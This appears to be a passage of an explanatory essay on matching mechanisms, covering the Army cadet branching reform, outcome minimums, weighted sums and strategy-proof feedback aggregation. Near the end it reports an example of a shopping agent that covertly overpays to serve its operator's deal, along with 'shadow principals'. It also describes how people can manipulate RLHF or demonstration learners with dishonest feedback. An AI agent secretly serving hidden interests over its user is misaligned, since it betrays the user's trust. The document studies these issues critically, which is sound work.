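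Suppose a branch has four places, and five cadets with the same rating want it. In order of merit they are P, Q, R, S and T, and only S and T volunteer to serve three extra years. Both move ahead of the others, so the places go to S, T, P and Q. Only one cadet can owe the extra years, and that is T, who has the lowest merit. S therefore gets an ordinary place ahead of the higher-ranked R by offering years that the Army never requires S to serve. If R had been the only volunteer, R would have owed three extra years for a place that R could have had without volunteering.

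Both things happened to cadets in the Class of 2020. Eighty-five owed extra years they could have avoided by not volunteering, compared with an average of 22 a year under the previous algorithm. Eighteen got ordinary places only because they had volunteered. Seventy-five lost out to someone with lower priority, compared with an average of 20 before. Staff had been able to correct the earlier errors by cancelling the extra years, but to correct some of the new ones, they would have had to move cadets between branches.

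Cadets knew something was wrong. West Point showed them the results of a trial run so that they could revise their choices, and one cadet complained that this had "just created chaos". In a survey, 39 per cent correctly described when the Army would require the extra years, while 43 per cent thought it would do so only if they had needed the help. Better advice would not have solved the problem, because an AI adviser loyal to S would have recommended that S volunteer at R's expense, and one loyal to R would have recommended that R volunteer at Q's expense. Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021) report in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design* that West Point's leaders decided that rewarding false reports was damaging cadets' trust in each other and in the Army.

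### How the Army repaired the system

The Class of 2021 used a different form and algorithm. Cadets could now rank a branch with ordinary service and the same branch with three extra years of service as separate items. For example, a cadet could rank aviation first, engineers second and aviation with extra years third, which the old form did not allow.

The algorithm is a version of the cumulative offer mechanism, an extension of deferred acceptance in which people propose a post together with the terms on which they would take it. Each cadet proposes the best item on their list that no branch has yet rejected. The branch looks at every proposal it has received so far, including earlier ones, and holds those that its choice rule selects. This continues until no cadet without a place has anything left to propose. The choice rule has two steps:

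1. The branch fills its ordinary places, three-quarters of the total in the example, from the proposals for ordinary service, in order of priority.
2. It fills the remaining places from the cadets who are left, using an order in which an offer of extra years raises a cadet's priority.

In the example, P, Q and R take the three ordinary places. T can get ahead of S for the fourth place by offering three more years, but if S makes the same offer, S wins on merit. S then owes the three extra years, because S needed to offer them to get in, and R keeps an ordinary place.

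Greenberg and colleagues prove that, when cadets rank branches and terms together, only this mechanism meets five conditions that express the Army's aims. Four are the conditions of the earlier theorem, adapted to allow for length of service. The fifth requires the mechanism to apply the Army's chosen exchange rate between merit and extra years of service. Only 36 of the 994 cadets in the Class of 2021 needed the more detailed form, because they ranked another option between their favourite branch and its longer-service version. But the form also removed the guesswork for everyone who wanted to list their choices honestly.

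### Goals that priorities cannot express

The cadet reform worked because the Army could express its goals as an order of cadets at each branch, but some goals can't be expressed that way. A priority order doesn't help a remote clinic if no doctor applies there. Roth and Peranson cite Roth's proof that, without couples or other links, every stable matching fills the same posts, so if the clinic has a vacancy under one stable matching, no other stable matching will fill it.

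Priorities also cannot depend on where everyone else ends up. In the earlier example of two engineers, the firm did best when the excellent manager took the weaker engineer. Headquarters could give the weaker engineer priority for that manager's post, but this would be a mistake in any year when the weak manager's post had closed. A rule that only ranks the people at each post cannot adjust for that.

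The three-officer example shows how much priorities can improve outcomes. Suppose headquarters gives priority at each post to whoever has the highest outcome score, and uses the units' rankings to break ties. A and B both apply to X, where they tie on 6, and B gets the post because unit X prefers B. A then applies to Y, where C has the higher score, and ends up at Z. The total rises from 15 to 21, and B and C both get their first choice.

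No set of priorities can raise it to 24 if every officer is eligible for every post. Reaching 24 means placing A at Z, B at Y and C at X. Deferred acceptance would produce that matching only if each post rejected at least one officer who preferred it to the post they finally got. But with three officers and three posts, the process ends as soon as the last post receives its first applicant, so that post never rejects anyone.

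Headquarters could still get its 24 points by making only A eligible for Z, only B for Y and only C for X. This would meet all four conditions of the theorem and leave the officers nothing to choose.

### Who does the weighing

Whoever writes the priorities and eligibility rules has therefore already weighed the institution's goals against people's wishes. Greenberg and colleagues describe a Chinese city where, until 2014, families could pay for higher priority at some high-school places. Ordinary tuition was 1,600 yuan a year. Paying 3,333 yuan made up for a shortfall of up to 10 exam points, 5,000 yuan for up to 20 and 6,000 yuan for up to 30. The cadet mechanism could apply this policy perfectly, leaving no pupil with a complaint under the published rules, but a pupil whose parents could not pay might still object to the rules themselves. Some people in the Army likewise thought it unfair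 that cadets low on the merit list could "buy" a branch ahead of cadets above them.

*Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) offers a method that answers part of this objection. Sönmez developed it for outsiders who want to reform an institution that has not asked for their help. The designer first finds out what the people involved think the institution is for, often by studying its history. The designer then checks whether the existing rules achieve that purpose, traces any failure to its cause, and changes only the part at fault. Sönmez compares the method to minimally invasive surgery.

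On this approach, the people responsible decide how much merit should give way to retention, and the designer can show them what each option would do. Greenberg and colleagues re-ran the 2021 match under different policies. With 15 per cent of places open to offers of longer service, between 38 and 55 cadets would have owed extra years, depending on how far an offer could raise a cadet's priority. With 65 per cent, the range was 65 to 118. A similar analysis of the previous year's data had led the Army to raise the share from 25 to 35 per cent and to give most volunteers a bigger advantage. The Army rejected the strongest version of this advantage because the branches did not want low-rated cadets to benefit as much. Such forecasts are much more reliable when cadets have no reason to misreport their preferences.

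This view gives a good answer to when the weighing should be done. Somebody has to do it, and people can argue with a published exchange rate more easily than with an official's or an AI's judgement in a single case. The view is weaker on who should do the weighing. The Army asked cadets what kind of form they preferred, but its leaders and the branches decided how much priority cadets should get for three years of service. Even listing an institution's aims takes judgement. In 2021 Greenberg and colleagues named three objectives for the cadet system, and they added respect for merit only in the later version of their paper.

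Leaving priorities alone also protects whoever already benefits from them, and a designer may change their effect by accident. Sönmez recounts that Boston's priority for children living near a school in practice disappeared between 2005 and 2013, though nobody intended this. An AI intermediary that applies published priorities faithfully could repeat such an error for years, so someone needs to check the results against the purpose of the rules.

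### What the lower total buys

With the units' own rankings as priorities, deferred acceptance gives the three officers a total of 15, nine points below headquarters' best. Replacing the units' rankings with headquarters' scores recovers six of those points, and the officers still choose as freely as before. The remaining three are lost because the officers choose. This fits the evidence from Cowgill and colleagues' company, where managers' rankings were a poor guide to what the company wanted. However, the split depends on how the tie between A and B at X is broken. If A had won it, the total with headquarters' scores would have been 17.

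Accepting the lower total does not make C content, because C gets a last choice. The trial in the Army's officer marketplace is a test of whether honouring preferences retains more people in practice.

Headquarters does get lists that it has good reason to believe, at least from the officers. These show which posts people avoid, so headquarters can improve those posts or offer something in return for taking them, as the Army did with length of service. It can also tell C that unit X took B and unit Y took A, and that each unit ranks the officer it took above C, which C can check. Under the 24-point matching, headquarters would have to tell B that unit X went to C, whom the unit ranks last, because of a score that headquarters had calculated itself.

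## Two compromises: a guaranteed minimum for the institution and a weighted sum

In the three-officer example, deferred acceptance with the units' own rankings gave a total outcome score of 15, and headquarters' favourite matching gave 24. Two kinds of rule are compromises between these. Headquarters can set a minimum standard for the total or average outcome score and let people choose freely as long as the matching can still meet it. Or the AI intermediary can add up everyone's interests, including headquarters', and pick the matching with the highest weighted sum. Only the weighted sum requires the AI to weigh interests against each other, and it is probably closer to what people have in mind when they say that an AI should balance the interests of those it serves.

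### Free choice above a minimum

Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2020), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, designed a rule of the first kind, the constrained priority mechanism. Two of the three had also worked on GeoMatch, which ignores preferences, and the new rule was meant to bring them in. It is serial dictatorship with one extra test. Suppose n people need posts and headquarters wants an average score of at least m. The final matching M must then satisfy

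(1/n) Σ v(i, M(i)) ≥ m

where v(i, M(i)) is, as before, the outcome score of person i in the post they receive. The procedure has five steps:

1. Headquarters sets m, after checking that at least one matching reaches it.
2. A lottery puts the people in order.
3. The program takes the first person's top choice and calculates the best average that the placement of everyone else could still produce. If this is at least m, the person gets the post for good. If not, the program tries the next post on the list.
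4. The program does the same for each person in turn, using the posts that still have room.
5. People may rank only some posts and treat the rest as equally bad. Anyone who cannot have a post they ranked waits until the end, when the program places all those waiting so as to get the highest score.

Each test is an assignment problem of the kind that the Hungarian algorithm solves, so the method is practical for large groups.

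Officers A, B and C go in that order, and the total must be at least 17. A wants X and gets it, because the other two can still bring the total to 18. B also wants X, but it is taken, so B gets its next choice, Z. This leaves Y for C and makes the total exactly 17, which is allowed. If the minimum is 21, A can have neither X nor Y, because the best totals with A in those posts are 18 and 17. A goes to Z, B to X and C to Y. If the minimum is 24, B cannot have X either, and the result is headquarters' favourite matching, with A at Z, B at Y and C at X.

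The minimum of 17 doesn't affect the officers, since serial dictatorship in this order reaches 17 anyway. The minimum of 24 leaves them no choice. Between the two, a small increase can do a lot of harm. With a minimum of 18, A still takes X, but giving B its second choice would leave the total one point short. B has to go to Y and C to Z, so two officers get their last choice because the minimum rose by one point. If B had drawn the first turn instead, B would have gone to X, A to Z and C to Y under the same minimum. Headquarters would have had 21 points, and two officers would have gotten their first choice.

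The order also mattered in simulations, where Acharya and colleagues tried 100 random orders in each of several settings. The share of people who got one of their top three choices typically differed by 13 percentage points between the best order and the worst. They suggest letting people whose scores differ little from post to post choose first, because their choices use up little of the margin above the minimum. In the example, this puts A last, and headquarters gets 21. A is therefore disadvantaged for being unusually good at the post A least wants. Acharya and colleagues warn that such an order could move people from some backgrounds down the queue. Headquarters also cannot pick the order that looks best after reading the lists, because people could then gain by misreporting their preferences.

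### Why an honest list is safe

The mechanism is strategy-proof for the same reason as ordinary serial dictatorship. The scores and the minimum now help determine which posts are open to a person, but the person's own list still does not. An AI adviser can therefore tell every officer to rank the posts truthfully, even if the same AI enforces headquarters' minimum. However, an officer who would like some posts better than others but leaves them unranked out of ignorance may regret it, because the program will place that officer by score.

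The mechanism is also constrained efficient, meaning that no other matching that meets the minimum would make one of the people being matched better off without making another worse off. Suppose there were such a matching, and consider the first person in the order who would do better under it. Everyone who chose earlier would have the same post in both matchings, so the better post must have been open when this person's turn came, and they would have taken it.

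Taking turns still can't produce some good compromises. Acharya and colleagues give an example in which two people both most want the same place, though neither would score well there. Whoever goes first takes it, and the other has to accept their last choice to bring the average up to the minimum. Giving both people their second choice would also meet the minimum, but no order of turns produces that matching.

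Adding the extra test to other rules can reward people for misstating their preferences. In top trading cycles, people start with provisional posts and swap them. If trading starts from headquarters' favourite matching and stops at the first swap that would breach the minimum, a person whose honest request leads to a forbidden swap can do better by asking for their second choice. Under the constrained priority mechanism, a request that fails the test does not disadvantage the person who made it, because the program moves down the list.

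Like ordinary serial dictatorship, the mechanism ignores how units rank people, so it can leave some people with justified envy. Acharya and colleagues left these rankings out deliberately, partly because governments fear that towns would discriminate against refugees of some nationalities. An intermediary would also find the result harder to explain than one from deferred acceptance. It could tell A that X was closed because no way of filling the other posts would have reached 21, but A could not check this without seeing B's and C's scores.

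### Refugees and kindergartens

Acharya and colleagues tested the mechanism on records of 561 refugee families who arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016. A model trained on earlier arrivals predicted each family's chance of finding work within 90 days in each of about 40 places. Nobody had asked the families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred their preferences from the places that similar families had tended to leave. They also tested the mechanism on 1,000 kindergarten pupils at 33 schools in Tennessee, using predicted test scores as the outcome and treating transfers to other schools as a sign of dissatisfaction.

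| | Refugee families | Kindergarten pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome in the actual placements | 34% employed | 1,490 points |
| Average outcome with a minimum too low to matter | 41% employed | 1,502 points |
| Share in one of their top three places | 25% | 42% |
| Average outcome with the highest possible minimum | 52% employed | 1,519 points |
| Share in one of their top three places | 15% | 10% |

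Predicted employment rises by seven points even when preferences lead, mostly because each family ranked only ten places and the program placed families by score if it could not give them any of the ten. When families ranked every place, predicted employment was 36 per cent.

Going from the lowest minimum to the highest would raise refugee employment by 11 percentage points and cut the share of families in a top-three place by 10 percentage points. The first increases in the minimum hurt families little and the last ones hurt them most, so a moderate minimum looks like a good compromise. The tradeoff is worse for the schools. The highest minimum adds 17 points, a fifth of a standard deviation, but lowers the share of pupils in a top-three school by 32 percentage points. Nearly all pupils want the same schools (the average correlation between two pupils' rankings is 0.93, against 0.67 for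 refugee families), so it is harder to give them schools they rank highly.

These are predictions, and GeoMatch's gain in the Swiss trial fell well short of its back-test. The preferences are also guesses, since a family may stay somewhere it dislikes because moving is expensive. When the researchers adjusted for the cost of moving, fewer families got a top-three place at every minimum, though the pattern was similar. The direction of the trade-off is easy to believe, but an institution would need real preference lists to know how large the trade-off is.

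Acharya and colleagues suggest telling people their predicted outcomes in each place, in the hope that their wishes will move closer to the planner's. Refugees' inferred preferences were almost unrelated to where they would find work, so their wishes could move much closer. But there is reason to doubt that they would, because the score icons at the company Cowgill and colleagues studied seem to have changed few minds.

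### Adding everyone's interests together

A minimum standard protects headquarters up to a point and gives it no say beyond that. Under a weighted sum, every gain or loss counts, whoever it falls on. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding. In the compact form that Mongin (1994) gives, the theorem has three premises:

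- Each person's preferences between risky prospects follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
- The preferences of whoever judges for the group follow it too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the judge.

The judge's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, V = Σ wᵢuᵢ, plus a constant that does not affect any choice. The weights are all positive if the third premise also requires that a prospect be better whenever it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

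A's favourite post, X, has a utility of 1, and A's last choice, Z, has a utility of 0. Y has a utility of 0.7 if A would consider it just as good as a 70 per cent chance of X and a 30 per cent chance of Z.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Translated to two officers, it compares two coin tosses. In one, heads gives A a post worth a and B a post worth b, while tails gives both their worst post. In the other, heads gives A the post worth a and B the worst, while tails gives B the post worth b and A the worst. Each officer has the same even chance of the same good post in both cases, so neither minds which toss takes place, and the judge may not mind either. Writing V(a, b) for the judge's utility, this means that

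V(a, b) + V(0, 0) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b)

If V(0, 0) is set at zero, helping both officers is worth the sum of helping each alone. When only A's post is at stake, the judge has to follow A's preferences, so V(a, 0) equals a fixed weight times a. The same is true for B, so V(a, b) is a weighted sum of a and b.

The third premise makes the judge's view depend on individuals alone, and Harsanyi meant it to exclude "the separate interests of a superindividual state". An army headquarters resembles such a state, so the premise seems to exclude its interests too. A designer can still add headquarters to the sum as one more party, with the outcome score as its utility, and the algebra works the same way. But the moral argument for the sum is then weaker, because it concerns people. It is strongest where the outcome score stands in for the patients or citizens whom the institution serves.

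*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) discusses two older objections to the weighted sum. Amartya Sen objected that numbers derived from choices between gambles need not measure how well off anyone is, so it is unclear what the sum measures. Peter Diamond's objection concerns fairness under risk. If A and B want X equally badly and have equal weights, the sum is the same whether A gets X outright or the two toss a coin for it. Most people would prefer the coin toss, and the lottery for turns in the constrained priority mechanism satisfies that preference.

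The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so someone has to decide how many units of B's utility count as much as one unit of A's.

### The three officers under a weighted sum

Suppose an AI intermediary gives each officer three satisfaction points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a last, then adds half the total outcome score to the sum of these points. This scale is accurate only if the step from first to second choice matters as much as the step from second to last, and a preference list doesn't show whether it does.

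| Matching | Total score | Satisfaction points | Half the score plus the points | The same sum if A claims 6, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–Z, B–Y, C–X | 24 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| A–Z, B–X, C–Y | 21 | 7 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| A–X, B–Y, C–Z | 18 | 5 | 14 | 17 |
| A–X, B–Z, C–Y | 17 | 8 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| A–Y, B–Z, C–X | 17 | 6 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| A–Y, B–X, C–Z | 15 | 6 | 13.5 | 11.5 |

With honest reports, the AI sends A to Z, B to X and C to Y, for a sum of 17.5. This is a sensible compromise, with two first choices and a total score of 21, but A gets a last choice. Suppose A now says that X is worth six points and the other posts nothing, still using six points in all. The AI then sends A to X, B to Z and C to Y, for a sum of 19.5. A moves from last choice to first, B drops from first to second, and headquarters loses four points. An AI that gives weight to how strongly people say they feel is open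 to this trick, and a personal assistant working for A could find it easily.

Headquarters could try to stop the trick by not letting officers state how strongly they feel. Each officer's first choice would count as 1, the second as ½ and the last as 0, and headquarters' own interest would be scaled from 0, for a total of 15, to 1, for a total of 24. With equal weights, A–X, B–Z, C–Y wins narrowly with 2.72, against 2.67 for A–Z, B–X, C–Y. But if B falsely ranks Z last, the first sum falls to 2.22 and B gets X, B's first choice. Fixing the points prevents the crudest exaggeration, but officers can still gain by misreporting the order of their choices.

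### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to what might happen, but headquarters and officers often disagree about these. For example, headquarters may be confident that a posting leads to promotion while the officers doubt it. Mongin and Pivato consider the theorem's failure in such cases a more serious problem than Sen's objection.

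In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what should replace the fixed weights. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan before they see the cake. No fixed weights can produce this plan. Bob always gets the whole cake if Alice's share of the weight is under a third, Alice always gets it if her share is over two-thirds, and they always split it if her share is in between.

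The general result concerns plans that are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan would raise one party's expectations without lowering another's. Critch and Russell prove that an agent following such a plan must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must keep changing the weights. After a series of observations, party j's weight is proportional to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations, given the agent's actions)

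where wⱼ is the starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability that party j's beliefs gave to those observations. If Alice and Bob start out equal, a red cake shifts the balance to nine to one in Alice's favour. If they share the same beliefs, the probabilities are always equal, the weights never move, and Harsanyi's formula returns as a special case.

For an army, the effect could be large. Suppose headquarters is 80 per cent sure that an officer sent to a remote base will still be serving a year later, while officers put the chance at 20 per cent. If the first such officer stays, the weighting moves from even to four to one in headquarters' favour. If a second stays and both sides treat the cases as independent, it becomes 16 to one. Headquarters has years of records, so it would probably win most of these implicit bets, and the AI would increasingly serve it.

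Both sides might accept that in advance and object to it later. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties must remain willing to keep the agreement after the bets have been settled. In an institution, officers may have to live with weights shifted by a bet made before they joined. The plan can also look bad to an outsider. Whatever the cake's colour, one person gets 30 and the other nothing, whereas sharing would have given them 40 in total. They agree to the plan only because they expect different colours. Mongin and Pivato describe this as a conflict between judging prospects before and after the uncertainty is resolved. When beliefs differ, no rule fully satisfies both standards.

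### Learning from people who have reasons to mislead

So far the AI has known what each party wants or taken their word for it, but in practice it has to find out. An assistance game models a robot that acts for a human and learns what the human values from what the human does. When the robot serves only one person, that person wants it to learn correctly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several humans with different aims. The robot tries to maximise some measure of their joint welfare, such as the sum of their rewards, while each human tries to maximise their own. Each human therefore has a reason to mislead the robot about what they value.

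Allan Gibbard's theorem on voting implies that no choice of rule will remove this problem in general. Suppose a group must choose one outcome from three or more, people may rank the outcomes in any order, and the rule involves no chance. Then the only rules under which everyone always has a best report, whatever the others do, either let one fixed person decide or restrict the choice to two outcomes. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use lotteries. To always give everyone a best report, such a rule must be a random mixture of rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let a single person choose from a set of options. Fickinger and colleagues show that both results apply to robots that learn from demonstrations, as long as people care much more about what the robot will do than about the demonstration itself.

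In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that one widely used family of learning methods is easy to mislead. These methods look for behaviour whose features match the average of the demonstrations, and a computer can quickly work out which demonstration would move that average to where a given person wants it. For example, an AI might watch three nurses and then set everyone's night shifts at the average number they worked. If two of them work three night shifts a month, a third who would like the number to be six can get it by working 12.

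The example also suggests a remedy, because 12 night shifts are hard work. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if people produce enough of the reward through their own actions while the AI is learning. Let β be the importance a person attaches to the direct results of their own demonstration, compared with what the AI does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, people do best by demonstrating honestly under any mechanism once β exceeds M, because they would lose more by misleading the AI than they could gain. Smaller values of β can also reduce manipulation. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of cases open to manipulation falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1.

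Institutions could use this idea by watching what people do when something is at stake. West Point did something similar when it let cadets gain priority by agreeing to extra service, since a cadet with only a mild liking for aviation would hesitate to volunteer. Trial placements are less promising because the theorem would require the trial to matter more to an officer than the posting that follows, and a month at a base matters less than three years there. People's choices also show what they like best more clearly than how much they like it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that learns only each person's favourite may choose badly for the group indefinitely.

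### Why assignment is an easier problem

The constrained priority mechanism is strategy-proof, is not a dictatorship, and can produce more than two outcomes. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that an officer might rank the outcomes in any order. In assignment, an outcome is a whole matching of officers to posts. Three officers and three posts allow six matchings, which can be ranked in 720 orders. But an officer who cares only about their own post has just six possible rankings, one for each order of the three posts, and is always indifferent between the two matchings that give them the same post. Because of this indifference, the mechanism can let officers choose their own posts in turn. Once A has taken post X, A doesn't mind how B and C divide the other two, so B can choose next without giving A any reason to lie.

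The escape works only if people care about nothing but their own assignments. It fails for couples who want posts near each other, officers who want to serve with friends, and anyone who cares who their commander will be. It fails most plainly for headquarters, which has an interest in the whole matching. The constrained priority mechanism avoids this last problem by giving headquarters no choices to make during the matching. Headquarters fixes its scores and minimum beforehand, and the program treats them as limits on what people can choose.

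A weighted sum lacks this advantage. Some assignment rules are strategy-proof, but maximising the sum of what people report is not, as the example of A and B showed. Under the constrained priority mechanism, A's report selects from a set of posts that A cannot change, whereas under the weighted sum A can change which posts are available by exaggerating a preference.

### Recent work on honest feedback

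Developers of language models face the same problem when they train one model on many people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes these people as strategic agents once they understand how the developer will combine their feedback.

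*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one person can gain at the group's expense by giving dishonest feedback. Suppose the first of two people cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. One style of answer offers half a unit of each, and another offers three-quarters of a unit of accuracy and no warmth. If both people are honest, the balanced style wins because its total value to them is 1, against 0.75 for the accurate style. If the first person pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their views on warmth cancel out and the accurate style wins. The first person gains a quarter of a unit and the second gets nothing. In the worst case, one dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

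Making the method strategy-proof can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to prove that, with k people, any strategy-proof method can end up with no more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. They propose a method that is only approximately strategy-proof. It estimates how much each person values each feature and takes the median across people for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. Someone already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating further, because the median doesn't change. The remaining gain from lying shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, and if the number of people also grows, the outcome approaches the best one.

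The median would be less useful to an intermediary that assigns people. The guarantee assumes that the AI can adjust each feature separately, but posts come as bundles, so nobody can offer an officer the location of one base with the work of another. It also needs many people with a say in the same decision. When the only parties are headquarters and one officer, taking the median of their two views doesn't resolve a disagreement between them.

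*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds more ways to keep people honest by assuming that their preferences vary less. In its model, each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the AI's answers. Two families of rules are then strategy-proof. One takes a separate vote on each question. The other, random dictatorship, picks a person by lottery and answers as they would. Both count which side people are on and ignore how strongly they feel, so nobody gains by exaggerating. For the same reason, both can override a minority that cares intensely about something the majority slightly opposes. In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all achievable welfare, but its losses were limited in data on kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and 2,387 people's opinions of chatbot answers.

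Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary training on pooled, anonymous comparisons behaves like a vote on each question, and is strategy-proof, if people answer consistently and the training questions resemble those the model will later face. The apparent conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues arises because the methods they attacked estimate each person's preferences separately before combining them, which lets a person's claimed intensity count. People gain more from overstating how much they care when an AI models that intensity more carefully.

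Paying people can restore information about how strongly they hold their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that pay for feedback in a way that rewards honesty. An army with fixed pay scales would find these schemes hard to use, and a school system could hardly charge parents for expressing strong preferences.

### Who sets the minimum and the weights

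Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, guaranteeing someone a minimum level of welfare is equivalent to giving them extra weight in the sum. If person i starts with weight wᵢ, the guarantee raises it to wᵢ + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is zero unless the person would otherwise have fallen below the minimum. In the three-officer example, a minimum total of 21 gives the same matching as a sum in which each point of outcome score is worth between a quarter of a satisfaction point and a whole one, so a headquarters that insists on 21 has in effect chosen a weight in that range. The equivalence is not exact for assignments made in turn. When A went first under the minimum of 18, two officers got their last choice. No weight would have selected that matching, because another is better on both satisfaction and outcome score.

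A minimum is easier to argue about than a weighted sum. An officer who has never heard of utility can understand "at least 21 out of a possible 24", but "half the outcome score" has no meaning until somebody fixes the units. If headquarters restated its scores out of 100 instead of 10, the same formula would pick headquarters' favourite matching every time. Putting every party on a scale from 0 to 1 prevents this, but headquarters then counts as one party among four in the example and one among 1,001 in a regiment with a thousand officers. Somebody would still have to decide how many officers headquarters should count for, which is the original question again.

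The institution will ordinarily make these choices itself in both compromises. Acharya and colleagues let the planner fix the minimum in advance or look at the projected results for a range of minimums and pick one. If those projections use the current year's lists, people may try to influence the minimum through what they report, and the proof that honesty is safe no longer applies. Using last year's lists would avoid this problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such settings concentrate power in whoever chooses them, and leave it to others to decide who that should be.

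Neither compromise protects the data behind the scores from manipulation. The proof that the constrained priority mechanism is strategy-proof covers only preference lists and takes the scores as given. With the order A, B, C and a minimum of 17, B gets a second choice, Z. Suppose B doesn't mention a course in the speciality that Y needs and plays down some experience relevant to Z, so that B's score falls from 8 to 6 at Y and from 5 to 4 at Z. With A at X, the total can now reach only 16. The program refuses A both X and Y, A goes to Z, and B gets X. B has reported preferences truthfully and has moved from second choice to first by looking less useful elsewhere. The true total rises to 21, so headquarters has no reason to complain, and A will probably never find out why X was closed.

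Refugee placement has some protection against manipulation because facts such as age and nationality are hard to hide. Scores based on skills and experience are easier to manipulate, especially if an AI gathers that information by interviewing the same people whose preferences it records. Headquarters could rely on records that officers cannot edit, but it would then lose any information that only the officers can provide.

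## The view that one AI should not serve both sides

An officer will hesitate to tell an AI something private if the AI also works for headquarters. The simplest remedy is to separate the roles. A fixed rule does the matching, and each officer has an assistant that works for that officer alone. Headquarters and the units can have assistants too, but each assistant reports only to the party it works for. The US Army's human system already partly separates the roles, since account managers represent units and talent managers advise officers, although the talent managers also oversee the assignment process.

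Using separate assistants does little harm when the matching rule is a good one. Under deferred acceptance with officers applying, every loyal assistant advises its officer to list the posts honestly. Under immediate acceptance, loyal assistants come into conflict, because A gains by listing Y first and C loses. Each assistant still does its job, whereas a shared AI would have to let one of the two officers down.

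Using separate AIs also keeps apart information that is dangerous to combine. An AI that collects everyone's lists could tell a unit when to shorten its own, but an assistant working only for that unit would rarely know enough to do so.

### What agency law asks of an agent

Lawyers have dealt with divided loyalty for centuries. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare the legal idea of an agent with the one computer scientists use. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal a duty of loyalty, so everything the agent does in that role must be for the principal's benefit. If an agent is sent to buy goods for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000, the agent may not keep the difference. Because of this duty, the principal does not have to list in advance everything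 the agent must not do.

Riedl and Desai argue that the usual aims of AI training (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) do not include this duty. In their example, a user asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the lower price. Similarly, a shortage of people elsewhere in the fleet could keep a job that a sailor would have preferred off the sailor's list of ten suggested jobs.

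Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. An agent who discloses the principal is not a party to the resulting contract, which binds the principal and the third party. If the agent conceals the principal's existence, the third party can hold the agent responsible, which gives agents a reason to be open about whom they represent. By the legal definition, an assistant run by the Army is probably not the officer's agent, because the officer doesn't control it. It acts for the Army, and the officer needs to know that before confiding in it. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an AI agent serves without the user's knowledge.

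The law lets one agent act for both sides of a transaction. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on which Riedl and Desai draw, both sides must consent, and the agent must deal fairly with each and tell each that it also acts for the other. The agent must also tell each side any other fact that would reasonably affect that side's judgement, unless that side already knows the fact or has made clear that it does not want to know.

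These conditions fit an army badly. Consent means little if an officer can get a posting only through the Army's assistant. The duty to share facts is even harder to apply, because the facts headquarters most wants to know are often the ones an officer most wants to keep private.

The analogy has limits. Riedl and Desai write mainly about online commerce, and stress that courts can punish a disloyal human agent but not software. They offer agency law as a guide to what developers should build, and conclude that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal except where loyalty would break the law.

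### An officer's confidence

Suppose officer A tells an assistant that A's spouse is seriously ill, that the right hospital is near X, and that A may resign if sent anywhere else. Headquarters intends to use the matching with the highest total, which sends A to Z, B to Y and C to X for 24 points. If A resigns, the total falls by A's nine points to 15. Headquarters could instead send A to X, B to Y and C to Z, for a total of 18. It will prefer this matching if it thinks the chance of A resigning is more than two in three.

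Telling headquarters might therefore get A the post near the hospital, in which case C would drop from a second choice to a last. But headquarters might instead decide that A is likely to leave soon wherever A goes, and halve all of A's outcome scores. If those scores set the priorities, A would fall from a tie for second place at X to last, and would lose first place at Z to B. The assistant cannot be sure how headquarters would react, which is a good reason to let A decide whether to tell headquarters.

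An assistant that works only for A has a clear job. It tells headquarters nothing without A's permission, helps A rank the posts, and finds out whether the Army has a published priority for officers with a seriously ill relative. If there is one, A can decide whether to claim it and supply the evidence. The illness then counts in the matching under a rule that also applies to B and C, while the threat to resign plays no part unless A raises it.

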